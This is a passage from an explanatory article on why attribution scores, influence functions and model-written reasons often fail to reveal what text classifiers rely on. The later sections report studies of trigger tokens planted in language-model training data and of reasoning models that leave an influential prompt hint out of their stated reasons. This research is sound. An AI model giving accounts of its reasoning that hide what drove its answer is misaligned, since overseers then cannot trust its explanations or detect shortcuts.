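| a + b | 0 | 2 | 1 |

These formulas disagree only about messages that have one pattern without the other. Held-out messages from the same source also have both patterns or neither, so the developer can't use them to tell the formulas apart, however many they collect.

Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data, as in 5a − 3b. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the penalty. Since a and b are always equal here, both weights receive the same changes, and the difference between them stays the same. If the random starting weights were 0.3 and 0.1, training ends at 1.1 and 0.9. A different random start would have produced a different filter with the same accuracy.

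*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same held-out accuracy, even when the design and the data stay the same. The paper distinguishes this from cases in which a shortcut improves held-out accuracy. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Retraining that classifier would probably reproduce the fault, because the ink marks helped it to predict the labels. Retraining with an underspecified procedure can instead produce a model with different faults.

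### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured how much this kind of luck matters for a real classifier. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples. On MNLI pairs kept out of training, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two copies gave the same answer on 93.1 percent of the pairs on average.

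The copies were much less alike on HANS, the test set that catches models relying on word overlap. On one group of HANS pairs, the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise and does not follow from it. Accuracy on that group ranged from 5 to 55 percent. Three of its five subgroups show how uneven the luck was:

| Example of a pair in the subgroup | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
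|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The BERT model in the original HANS study misclassified every sentence pair with a swapped subject and object, which now looks partly like bad luck. But no copy did well on passives, so luck does not explain every failure.

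A copy that rejected 55 percent of the invalid inferences must have been using some information about word order, because every copy also accepted at least 93 percent of the rearranged hypotheses that did follow from their premises. Flipping a coin would have scored about 50 percent on both kinds. The worst copies accepted almost every hypothesis, whether or not it followed.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later examined the weights of the 100 copies and found that those that did relatively well on these pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins of the training penalty. This means that a gradual path from one kind to the other passes through models with a higher penalty, so more training on the same data would probably not turn a bad copy into a good one.

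D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger version of BERT. They used five versions that differed only in the random seed of their general training and fine-tuned each 20 times. MNLI accuracy varied by about one percentage point and had almost no relationship with accuracy on HANS (the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order). A developer who chose the model with the best held-out accuracy would effectively be choosing its HANS score at random. The seed of the general training also mattered, and a developer who downloads a pretrained model has no control over it.

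D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the result of a test like HANS describes one trained model, not a design or a training method. If a company retrains its detector every few months, old test results may not apply to the new version. Some kinds of reliance seem stable, however. UNMASK gave the same verdicts on BERT in three fine-tuning runs. A likely reason is that the training data determine only some of the patterns a model relies on. Very few MNLI training pairs contradict the assumption about word overlap, for example, so training does little to favor a model that doesn't rely on it.

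An advantage of underspecification is that a developer can train several equally accurate models and keep the one that does best on additional tests, with little or no loss of accuracy. In two other language tasks, D'Amour and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's accuracy and its use of gender stereotypes about occupations, which suggests that the models could be accurate without using the stereotypes. But this approach only works if the developer knows what to test for.

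### Three ways to score words

An attribution score is a number representing how much one word of an input contributed to the output. Three methods of calculating these scores are especially common.

**LIME**, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes shortened versions of a text by deleting random words, runs the classifier on each version, and fits a linear formula to the results. Versions closer to the original count for more in the fit. The formula's weights, one per word, are the attribution scores. The formula is a readable approximation of how the classifier treats texts close to the original.

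**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the words are the members, and v(S) is the classifier's score when only the words in the set S are present. In a text of n words, word i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words and |S| is the number of words in the set. The same number comes from adding the words one at a time in every possible order, recording how much the score changes when word i arrives, and taking the average. A text of 75 words, the shortest that Pangram accepts, has about 4 × 10²² sets of words, so programs have to estimate the values from a sample. The best-known program is SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017). Its standard version does not delete the missing features but averages the model's output over other values they could have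 had.

**Integrated gradients**, a method by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, uses the numbers that a network receives as input. For a text, these are the entries of the token vectors. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline b, such as a list of zeros, to the actual input x, and adds up how sensitive the output f is to each entry along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

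A word's score is the sum of the scores for the entries in its vector. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes that if f is linear, the formula reduces to (xⱼ − bⱼ) × wⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight. In the two-word spam filter, "free" therefore scores 2.5 when the baseline is an empty message. If the baseline is an average message and 40 percent of messages contain "free", it scores 1.5. The scores differ because they compare the message with different baselines, and neither is wrong.

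Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values divide a model's output additively among features while satisfying three properties, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and a fixed starting value. A missing feature must score zero. If someone changes the model so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, that feature's score must not fall. Integrated gradients has a similar list of properties, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such path methods as the continuous counterpart of Shapley values.

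SHAP and LIME both recover the weights of a linear classifier, but Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) observe in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that people want explanations mainly for models that are not linear.

### A word with a score of zero

Consider a classifier of film reviews that gives "good" a score of 1 and "not good" a score of −1. It gives 0 to "not" alone and to an empty text. There are two orders in which to build up "not good":

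| Order | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "good" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0 | −1 |
| "good", then "not" | −2 | +1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −1 | 0 |

The two values add up to −1, as they should. But deleting "good" from "not good" changes the score from −1 to 0, so the classifier does rely on "good" in this text. The word's Shapley value is 0 because it has two effects of equal size, one positive and one negative, which cancel when averaged. A developer who saw only that value could wrongly conclude that the word has no effect.

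The other methods can give the same answer. If LIME counts all four versions of the text equally, its weights are also −1 for "not" and 0 for "good". Integrated gradients gives the same values when applied to the simplest smooth formula that matches the four scores, g − 2ng, where g and n stand for "good" and "not". A developer could see the agreement among three methods as strong confirmation, though all three would be misleading in the same way. LIME does better here if it gives the empty text no weight, because its weights then become −2 for "not" and −1 for "good", which are the changes that each word makes to the full text, but it would be hard to know in advance which setting to use.

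An attribution score can have the wrong sign. In the version of the two-word spam filter that subtracts 3.0 when both words occur, adding "free" to a message that contains "meeting" lowers the spam score by 0.5. The Shapley value of "free" in that message is still +1.0, the average of this −0.5 and the +2.5 that "free" adds when "meeting" is absent.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example that is harder to excuse as an effect of averaging. Its two yes-or-no features could be whether a text contains "refund" and whether it contains "invoice". The model gives a score of 1 to every text that contains "refund". Without that word, the score is 1.5 if the text contains "invoice" and −0.5 if it doesn't. In a text with both words, "refund" alone guarantees the score, and deleting "invoice" changes nothing. But for that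 text SHAP, starting from the average score of 0.75, assigns 0 to "refund" and 0.25 to "invoice".

Such examples also exist for models with more than two features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, features irrelevant to a prediction can outrank relevant ones. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to some set of features that guarantees the prediction when held fixed, but would not if any one of them were left out. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) contains similar proofs and finds that the problem remains when there is a limit on how fast the output can change.

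### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

These examples do not show whether a better method could avoid the problem. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about a whole family of methods, under three conditions.

- **Completeness:** the attribution scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on a baseline.
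- **Linearity:** if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its attribution scores are the sums of theirs.
- **A rich enough class of models:** the model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones that bend many times. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition.

SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear. LIME's scores need not add up as completeness requires, so the theorem does not cover it, although LIME had the same problem with "not good".

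The theorem concerns using the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether its output would rise if a feature increased slightly. Any rule for turning scores into answers has one rate of correct answers when the truth is yes and another when the truth is no. For the models on which the rule does worst, these two rates add up to no more than 1, which is no better than flipping a coin.

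The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose a classifier's score depends only on the number of exclamation marks in a text, and texts with zero to four of them are equally common. Two possible classifiers are:

| Exclamation marks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from classifier A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Score from classifier B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

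Classifiers A and B both have an average score of 0.5, and both give 0.8 to a text with three exclamation marks. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.3, the difference between these scores, in both cases because there is no other feature. But deleting one exclamation mark lowers A's score to 0.5 and raises B's to 0.9, so no rule based only on the attribution can distinguish the two classifiers. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, since such a model can be a sum of parts that each depend on one feature.

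The example also shows why the class of models has to be rich. If the developer knew that the score was a straight-line function of the count, she could rule out classifier B and conclude from an attribution of 0.3 that each exclamation mark adds 0.3. Developers of neural text classifiers don't know of any similarly simple restriction on their models.

The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously, as token vectors do. A word is either present or absent, so the proofs about yes-or-no functions are more directly relevant to scores based on deleting words. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran their experiments on images and tabular data instead of text.

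Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that developers decide exactly what they want to learn from the scores, then find it out by running the model on suitable inputs. For example, to learn how the classifier's output for "not good" changes without "good", a developer can delete the word and run the classifier again.

### Replies and later results

The theorem shows that, in the worst case, the scores can do no better than guessing. It does not show that they usually do this badly on classifiers people actually train. Researchers have measured how often the scores are right by planting known patterns in training data. But a developer with an unfamiliar classifier cannot tell from the scores alone whether hers is a bad case.

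Günther and colleagues studied when an explanation of a single prediction is informative. They start with all the models that someone considers possible and that agree with the real one on a given input. An explanation is informative if the models that also share it form a simpler set, meaning one that is worse at fitting random labels. For linear models, the gradient at one point identifies the whole model. If the models may also have tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient gives only the slope of a wiggle. They prove that gradients are uninformative when any differentiable function is possible and that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general. Both become informative under tighter limits on the possible models, such as gradients that stay small or trees with few levels.

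They conclude that, unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability, current explanations of this kind are "meaningless". That goes too far, because a fine-tuned language model is not an arbitrary differentiable function, even if nobody knows how to describe the smaller set of functions it belongs to. Their definition also concerns whether an explanation narrows down the model as a whole, but someone accused of using AI might be satisfied with learning how the model treated one essay. Their suggestion that developers supply explanations for a whole region of inputs, not only one point, is still sensible.

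Létoffé and colleagues defend Shapley values in a different way, by blaming SHAP's failures on v, the function that assigns a value to each set of features, rather than on Shapley's formula. They propose a v based on whether fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction. If v is 1 for sets that do and 0 for others, "refund" scores 1 in their example and "invoice" scores 0, as one would want. Replacing SHAP's averages with plain deletion would not have been enough, because "refund" would then score 0.5 and "invoice" 1. But a guarantee must hold for every possible value of the other features. A program can check this for a small decision tree, but for a language model reading an essay there are far too many possible texts to check.

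Another defence of attribution scores is that their instability comes from training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete. They say that this is "not a criticism of SHAP". For example, take the formulas 2a, 2b and a + b, applied to a message with both patterns, with an empty message as the baseline. The attributions for a and b are 2 and 0 for the first formula, 0 and 2 for the second, and 1 and 1 for the third. Each pair is correct for its own formula, and the ranking changes because the model has changed.

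Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets, though their main evidence comes from decision-tree models and tables of data. (Their account of earlier work needs some caution, because they credit Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both.) They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models. This makes the ranking stable, but the averages describe the training procedure, and a developer needs to know about the particular model they have deployed. If one model gives two words scores of 2 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 2, the averages are 1 and 1, which is wrong for both models.

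*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) avoids some of these problems by scoring groups of features together. It proves that one score per feature can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that grouped scores can succeed for those functions. In the review classifier, the phrase "not good" would receive a single score of −1, so nobody would have to divide the score between the two words, though a person or an algorithm would still have to choose the groups.

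Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove a further limit that affects people who want to change a classifier's decision. Attribution scores cannot in general both indicate a change that would help and stay nearly the same when the input changes slightly. Imagine a detector that flags essays unless their sentences average fewer than 10 words or more than 20, and a writer who can alter the average by at most six. At 14 words per sentence she has to shorten her sentences, and at 16 she has to lengthen them. A score that moves smoothly from "shorten" to "lengthen" must pass through zero somewhere between, which means "no change", even though either change would help her there. One solution is to give her both recommendations instead of a single set of scores.

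### Testing one hypothesis at a time

These theorems don't prevent a developer from testing a specific hypothesis about which patterns a classifier relies on. One message that contains pattern a but not pattern b is enough to distinguish 2a, 2b and a + b.

A developer can test a claim about many texts by choosing 400 at random, editing a pattern out of each one, and recording the change in the probability of a label. Each change lies between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation is at most 1 and the standard error of the average is at most about 1/√400, or 0.05. This bound holds however complicated the classifier is, because it depends only on the random choice of texts. The average estimates the pattern's effect only for texts from the source she sampled, and only if the edits change nothing else that matters. She should also look at the individual changes, because a word like "free" can raise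 the probability in some messages and lower it in others, leaving an average near zero.

The theorems are a greater obstacle to listing every pattern a classifier relies on. For a single text of 75 words, a developer can test every one-word deletion in 75 runs and every pair in another 2,775, but she could never test all 4 × 10²² possible sets of words, and deletions are only one kind of edit. Attribution scores may still help her decide which deletions to try first. A misleading high score wastes one run of the classifier, but a misleading score of zero is worse because she would probably never test that word.

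## Experiments in which researchers planted the pattern

The proofs show that word-importance scores can mislead, but not how often. To measure that, researchers need a classifier whose patterns they already know, which ordinary training doesn't give them. They therefore plant a pattern in the training data, confirm that the trained classifier relies on it, and check whether an explanation method reveals it. With a language model that is already trained, they can plant the pattern in the prompt instead.

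### Invented tokens in reviews and comments

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) begins with a film review that a BERT classifier had scored. One common method for ranking the review's tokens by importance put "eastwood" first, two others put it last, and a fourth put it in the middle. A developer could not have told from these rankings whether the classifier relied on actors' names, because nobody knew which ranking was right.

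To get cases with a right answer, they copied some of the texts in a dataset, inserted tokens that occurred nowhere else, such as #0 and #1, and labelled each copy according to the tokens, whatever the text was about. The copies made each dataset 20 percent larger. They planted three kinds of pattern:

- **Single token:** #0 goes with label 0, and #1 with label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token also occurs in the text.
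- **Ordered pair:** both tokens occur, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The last two are more realistic than they look. BERT classifiers trained on film reviews have learned to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review, although "3" on its own doesn't indicate a bad film.

The researchers used film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, full reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. On each dataset they trained BERT and an LSTM, an older network that processes a text one token at a time. The classifiers trained on the planted data were right at least 99.7 percent of the time on test texts that all contained the pattern. Classifiers of the same design trained on the original data were right 50 percent of the time, which is chance, so the planted tokens must have made the difference. Accuracy on ordinary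 test texts fell by an average of at most 0.6 points, so a developer who checked only that figure would have noticed nothing wrong.

Bastings and colleagues then compared LIME and integrated gradients with two simpler methods. The first uses the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each entry in a token's vector. That gives hundreds of numbers per token, which a developer can reduce to one by averaging them or by taking their length, the square root of the sum of their squares. The second, "gradient times input", multiplies each number by the corresponding entry and adds the products. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for the short reviews. A random ranking would score between 5 and 10 percent.

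| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 99% | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| Gradient, average | 41% | 42% | 28% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 31% | 100% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 29% | 31% | 100% | 83% |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of mask or unknown-word tokens | 71% | 71% | 100% | 71% |
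| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 98% | 77% | 100% | 85% |

No method was best for both kinds of network. Gradient times input was excellent for the LSTM but poor for BERT. The length of the gradient was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only about one of the two tokens in an ordered pair. Small choices within a method mattered just as much. The methods in the first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn many numbers into one. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) found single planted tokens only 12 to 13 percent of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to its use of averages for this step.

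The results also show that proofs about attribution scores give a developer little help in choosing a method. Integrated gradients satisfies several desirable properties but did badly on BERT. The length of the gradient did best there, though it is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover it. However, a length is never negative, so it can show that a token matters but not which label the token favours.

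Bastings and colleagues recommend this method to anyone who uses BERT and suspects that a simple combination of tokens determines the label. The evidence supports little more than that, since they trained each classifier only once and tested no larger models. Their procedure may be more useful than their ranking of methods, because a developer with a different network can plant tokens in her own data, train a copy of the network on it, and find out which method works there.

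### Patterns that nobody suspects yet

All the test texts in that experiment contained the planted tokens. A developer who does not suspect a pattern may well be looking at explanations of texts without it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using images instead of text. They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. For some networks, they first added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the addition if putting it into new images changed the network's answer to that class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

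For images with a tag, the importance maps from tag-reliant networks usually highlighted the tag, but so did many of the maps from normal networks. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. An engineer who saw a map from the normal network would have wrongly concluded that the network relied on the tag.

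If an image has no tag, its map cannot highlight one. The maps from tag-reliant and normal networks differed somewhat, but an engineer with only one network has no normal copy to compare it with. The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it. They conclude that the methods are ineffective for detecting unknown patterns. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure how well the methods work and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some of them.

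The difficulty with missing tags also arises with text, because word scores for a message that doesn't contain "free" cannot show that the two-word spam filter relies on "free". The false alarms may not occur with text, because they depend on how image networks and their maps work.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Another kind of explanation points to training examples instead of words. If a detector flags an essay, its developer might want to know which of the training essays led it to do so. She could remove one example, retrain, and see how the result changed, but she would have to retrain once for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the change without retraining. The influence of a training example z on the penalty for another text z′ is

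I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z).

Here θ is the list of the model's weights and L is the penalty for one text. The gradient ∇L(θ, z) lists how fast the penalty for z changes with each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training penalty curves around the current weights. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H and dividing by n, the number of training examples, gives an estimate of how the weights would shift if the developer removed z. The remaining factor converts that shift into a change in the penalty for z′.

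A model with one weight makes the estimate easy to check. Suppose the weight is a guess at a number, the penalty is half the squared error, and the training examples are 1, 2 and 6. Training ends at their average, 3. H is 1, and the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so removing that example should change the weight by about −3/3 = −1. Retraining without it gives an average of 1.5, a change of −1.5. The estimate improves with more data because, with n examples, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so with 10,000 examples the two would be almost equal.

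The penalty of a neural network does not have such a simple shape, and for a large network H is far too big to invert, so researchers have to approximate the inverse. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, checked whether the approximation was good enough for BERT. They trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs, removed the 10 percent with the most positive influence on a given prediction, and retrained it. Its confidence in that prediction fell by 11.6 percent on average, but hardly changed when they removed a random 10 percent instead.

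Han and colleagues looked for a pattern that earlier work had already exposed, rather than one they had planted. This was the tendency to infer entailment from word overlap. For the HANS pair "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager", one of the training pairs that most influenced BERT's prediction was "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price". That pair is on a different topic and contains no passive, but its two phrases share most of their words in a different order. Across 30 HANS pairs, the most influential training pairs tended to have high overlap. The tendency was about a fifth as strong for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, and Han and colleagues infer that BERT relies less on overlap there.

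That inference is shaky. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so the training pairs that influence it most may have high overlap simply because they resemble it. Ordinary pairs have less overlap, so training pairs that resemble them would have less too. The tendency was also equally strong whether or not BERT had answered "entailment", though overlap should have favoured only one of those answers. Han and colleagues suggest that BERT recognised the overlap in both cases. They also concede that finding a pattern among the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* points out that a developer given a list of influential examples still has to notice the pattern, and it adds word scores to make this easier.

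### Doubts about influence functions

Other researchers soon questioned the estimates. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that they were fairly accurate for small image networks but often wrong for deep ones. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that estimates for neural networks can match the results of retraining poorly but still approximate a different quantity well. That quantity is roughly the effect of removing an example while keeping the model close to its current weights and outputs. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) similarly concludes that the estimates predict the effect of a limited amount of further fine-tuning, not of retraining from scratch. A developer might still use such estimates to find mislabelled examples, but she can't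 rely on them to show what her classifier would have learned from different data.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two language models, each with about seven billion weights, on data containing planted triggers. They then used three influence methods to look for the training examples behind a response to a trigger. With one trigger in the data, the top-ranked example was correct 72 to 82 percent of the time. With five different triggers, this fell to between 16 and 43 percent. A much simpler method, which looks for training texts whose internal vectors resemble those of the test text, was correct at least 95 percent of the time in both cases.

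Li and colleagues also mixed 20 harmful examples with 230 harmless ones and looked for the source of harmful responses. On one model, the simpler method ranked a harmful example first 97.7 percent of the time, while none of the influence methods did so more than 7.3 percent of the time. These comparisons favour the simpler method somewhat, because Li and colleagues assume that the most similar examples are the most influential. The assumption is safest for triggers, since a model can hardly learn a trigger from examples that don't contain it.

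Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, avoid the assumption by removing a natural pattern instead of planting an artificial one. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once on the full data and once without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction. One construction involves words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"). The model trained on all the data preferred the grammatical sentence in 86 percent of test pairs. The model trained without the relevant sentences did so in 54 percent, close to chance. The full model had evidently learned the construction from those sentences, so an influence method should identify them as the source.

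The best method found many of them. Of the ten sentences it ranked most influential, the share containing the construction was 86 percent for cases such as "there are few cars", about half for words like "anymore", and only 30 percent for reflexives like "himself". A search formula that only matches words scored 100 percent on the reflexives. Many of the method's other top-ten sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

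Influence methods did worse on facts. For models trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences contained only one of the two names in a fact, such as "Paris" without "France", and 19 percent contained both. These were small language models, not classifiers, and each was trained only once. Still, the experiment suggests the earlier pessimism was a little overdone. Influence functions seem to rank many relevant examples highly, but a developer who took the top example as the cause of a prediction would often be wrong.

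### Reasons that a language model writes

Instead of training a classifier, many developers now give a general language model a text and a list of labels and ask it to choose. They can also ask for its reasons, which takes almost no extra effort and produces an explanation in ordinary sentences. These reasons may be plausible without being faithful, meaning that they don't state what actually produced the label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that there is little reason to expect faithful explanations, because the model generates its explanation the same way as its label and has no extra information about how it arrived at that label. It also points out that asking for reasons can make the predictions worse, which means that the request itself can change the classifier.

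Researchers usually test the reasons a model gives for its answers by planting something in the prompt. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that models' explanations could omit features that had influenced the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They planted hints in the prompts and counted how often the models mentioned a hint they had used.

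*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) repeats the idea with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, and separates the thinking text from the final answer. It covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the model:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both thinking text and answer | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
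| Nowhere | 11.8% |

A reader who saw only the final answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of the cases, compared with 88 percent for a reader who also saw the thinking text. The rates varied greatly between models and between kinds of hint. A developer who runs such a model as a classifier therefore has reason to keep the thinking text, even if the user sees only a label and a sentence of justification.

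*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any explanation shorter than the full computation has to leave something out. But if the omitted item changed the answer, the explanation doesn't show a developer the shortcut she is looking for.

If researchers only count how often a model mentions influential hints, the model could get a perfect score by mentioning everything in its prompt. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts the cases where the planted item made no difference. For example, one question asks why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A faithful explanation should mention the added word "secretly" if it changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", and should leave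 it out if the answer stays the same.

The researchers measure the correlation between whether the planted word changes a model's answer and whether the model mentions the word. Suppose the word changes the answer to 100 questions and leaves the answer to another 100 unchanged. A model that mentions the word for 60 questions in each group has a correlation of 0, and so does one that always mentions it. A model that mentions it for 83 questions in the first group and 17 in the second has a correlation of 0.66.

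Cheah and colleagues tested whether two models, each with about eight billion weights, mentioned planted words that had influenced their answers. On tasks that included natural language inference, the correlation between influence and mention was near zero before special training. The researchers first fine-tuned the models to predict whether a planted word had changed their answer. The models became good at this, with correlations above 0.66, but their explanations still often omitted the influential words. Rewarding the models directly for mentioning a word when, and only when, it had mattered raised the correlation between influence and mention to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a task they had not trained on.

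This is encouraging because it shows that using a language model does not make unfaithful reasons inevitable. But the improvement carried over poorly from one kind of planted item to another. After training on random words, one model got somewhat better at mentioning phrases that expressed the user's opinion, but the other did not. Training on the opinion phrases did not help with random words. The measure also counts a word as influential only if it changes the answer, so a word that lowered the probability of a label from 0.95 to 0.55 would count as having no influence.

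### A test without planted words

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that random insertions produce unnatural inputs, and that tests based on tricking a model stop being informative once the tricks no longer work on better models. They use natural variation instead, on the premise that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

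They turned seven well-known datasets into short descriptions, for instance of a patient or an employee, and asked 18 models for a yes-or-no classification and an explanation. For each description they found a real one from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted how the first model would classify the second description, once without its explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

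gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictors were right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent across the 18 models, which included GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Explanations from a different model that gave the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

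Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The principle cannot fully explain the first choice, and an auditor who read only that explanation would have had no reason to suspect that sex mattered. Such cases usually did not involve protected characteristics, though. In income predictions, changing a person's education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing their sex, race or age made almost no difference.

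The result is good evidence that written reasons contain real information about a model's decisions, but its implications for classifiers of longer texts are less clear. Each description in these datasets is a short list of named features, so a model can explain itself by picking a few of them, whereas an essay has no such list. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examined models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing, and found that even on this structured data their explanations were fluent but only weakly faithful. Methods that test the model by altering its input were substantially more reliable but required much more computation. The paper proposes a compromise in which the model's stated reasons determine which alterations to try first.

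### How far the results carry over to natural patterns

Planted patterns are usually much stronger than natural ones. In the copied texts that Bastings and colleagues used, the tokens always determined the label. Going by Ravuru and Srivastava's counts, only about 53 percent of the MNLI pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. A classifier therefore learns to rely almost completely on #0 when it occurs, but to treat negation as one clue among many. A planted token is also easier to identify. A developer who sees #0 at the top of every ranking can tell immediately what the pattern is, but she could look at a hundred highlighted essays without realising that the classifier responds to how their arguments are arranged.

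In these experiments, methods did worse when the planted patterns were slightly more complicated. On BERT classifiers for toxic comments, LIME found the token every time when the pattern was a single token, but only 59 percent of the tokens when the pattern depended on context. Influence methods that worked with one trigger did badly with five. A high score on a planted pattern is therefore weak evidence that a method will find natural ones, though a low score is more informative. If gradient times input fails about seven times in ten to find a token that completely determines a BERT classifier's answer, there is little reason to trust it to find patterns that involve negation.

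A method might still score low only because invented tokens and random insertions are unlike anything in ordinary text. Bastings and colleagues reduced this risk for their two-token patterns by also inserting some of the tokens into ordinary examples, where they had no effect on the label.

Test cases could also come from patterns that a classifier picked up without anyone planting them. Researchers could take the six patterns that UNMASK confirmed in RoBERTa and count how many of them LIME, an influence function or a language model's own account would reveal to someone who didn't know the list. They would be less certain of the right answers than with #0, because UNMASK's edits are imperfect.

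## Reading a classifier's internal activity

A developer who has a classifier's weights can also record its activations, the numbers the network computes as it turns a text into a score. If the two-word spam filter were a network, its activations for a message might be (1, 0), meaning that "free" occurs and "meeting" does not, and anyone could read them. But a language model produces thousands of unlabelled numbers at every layer, so researchers need a way to find out what they represent.

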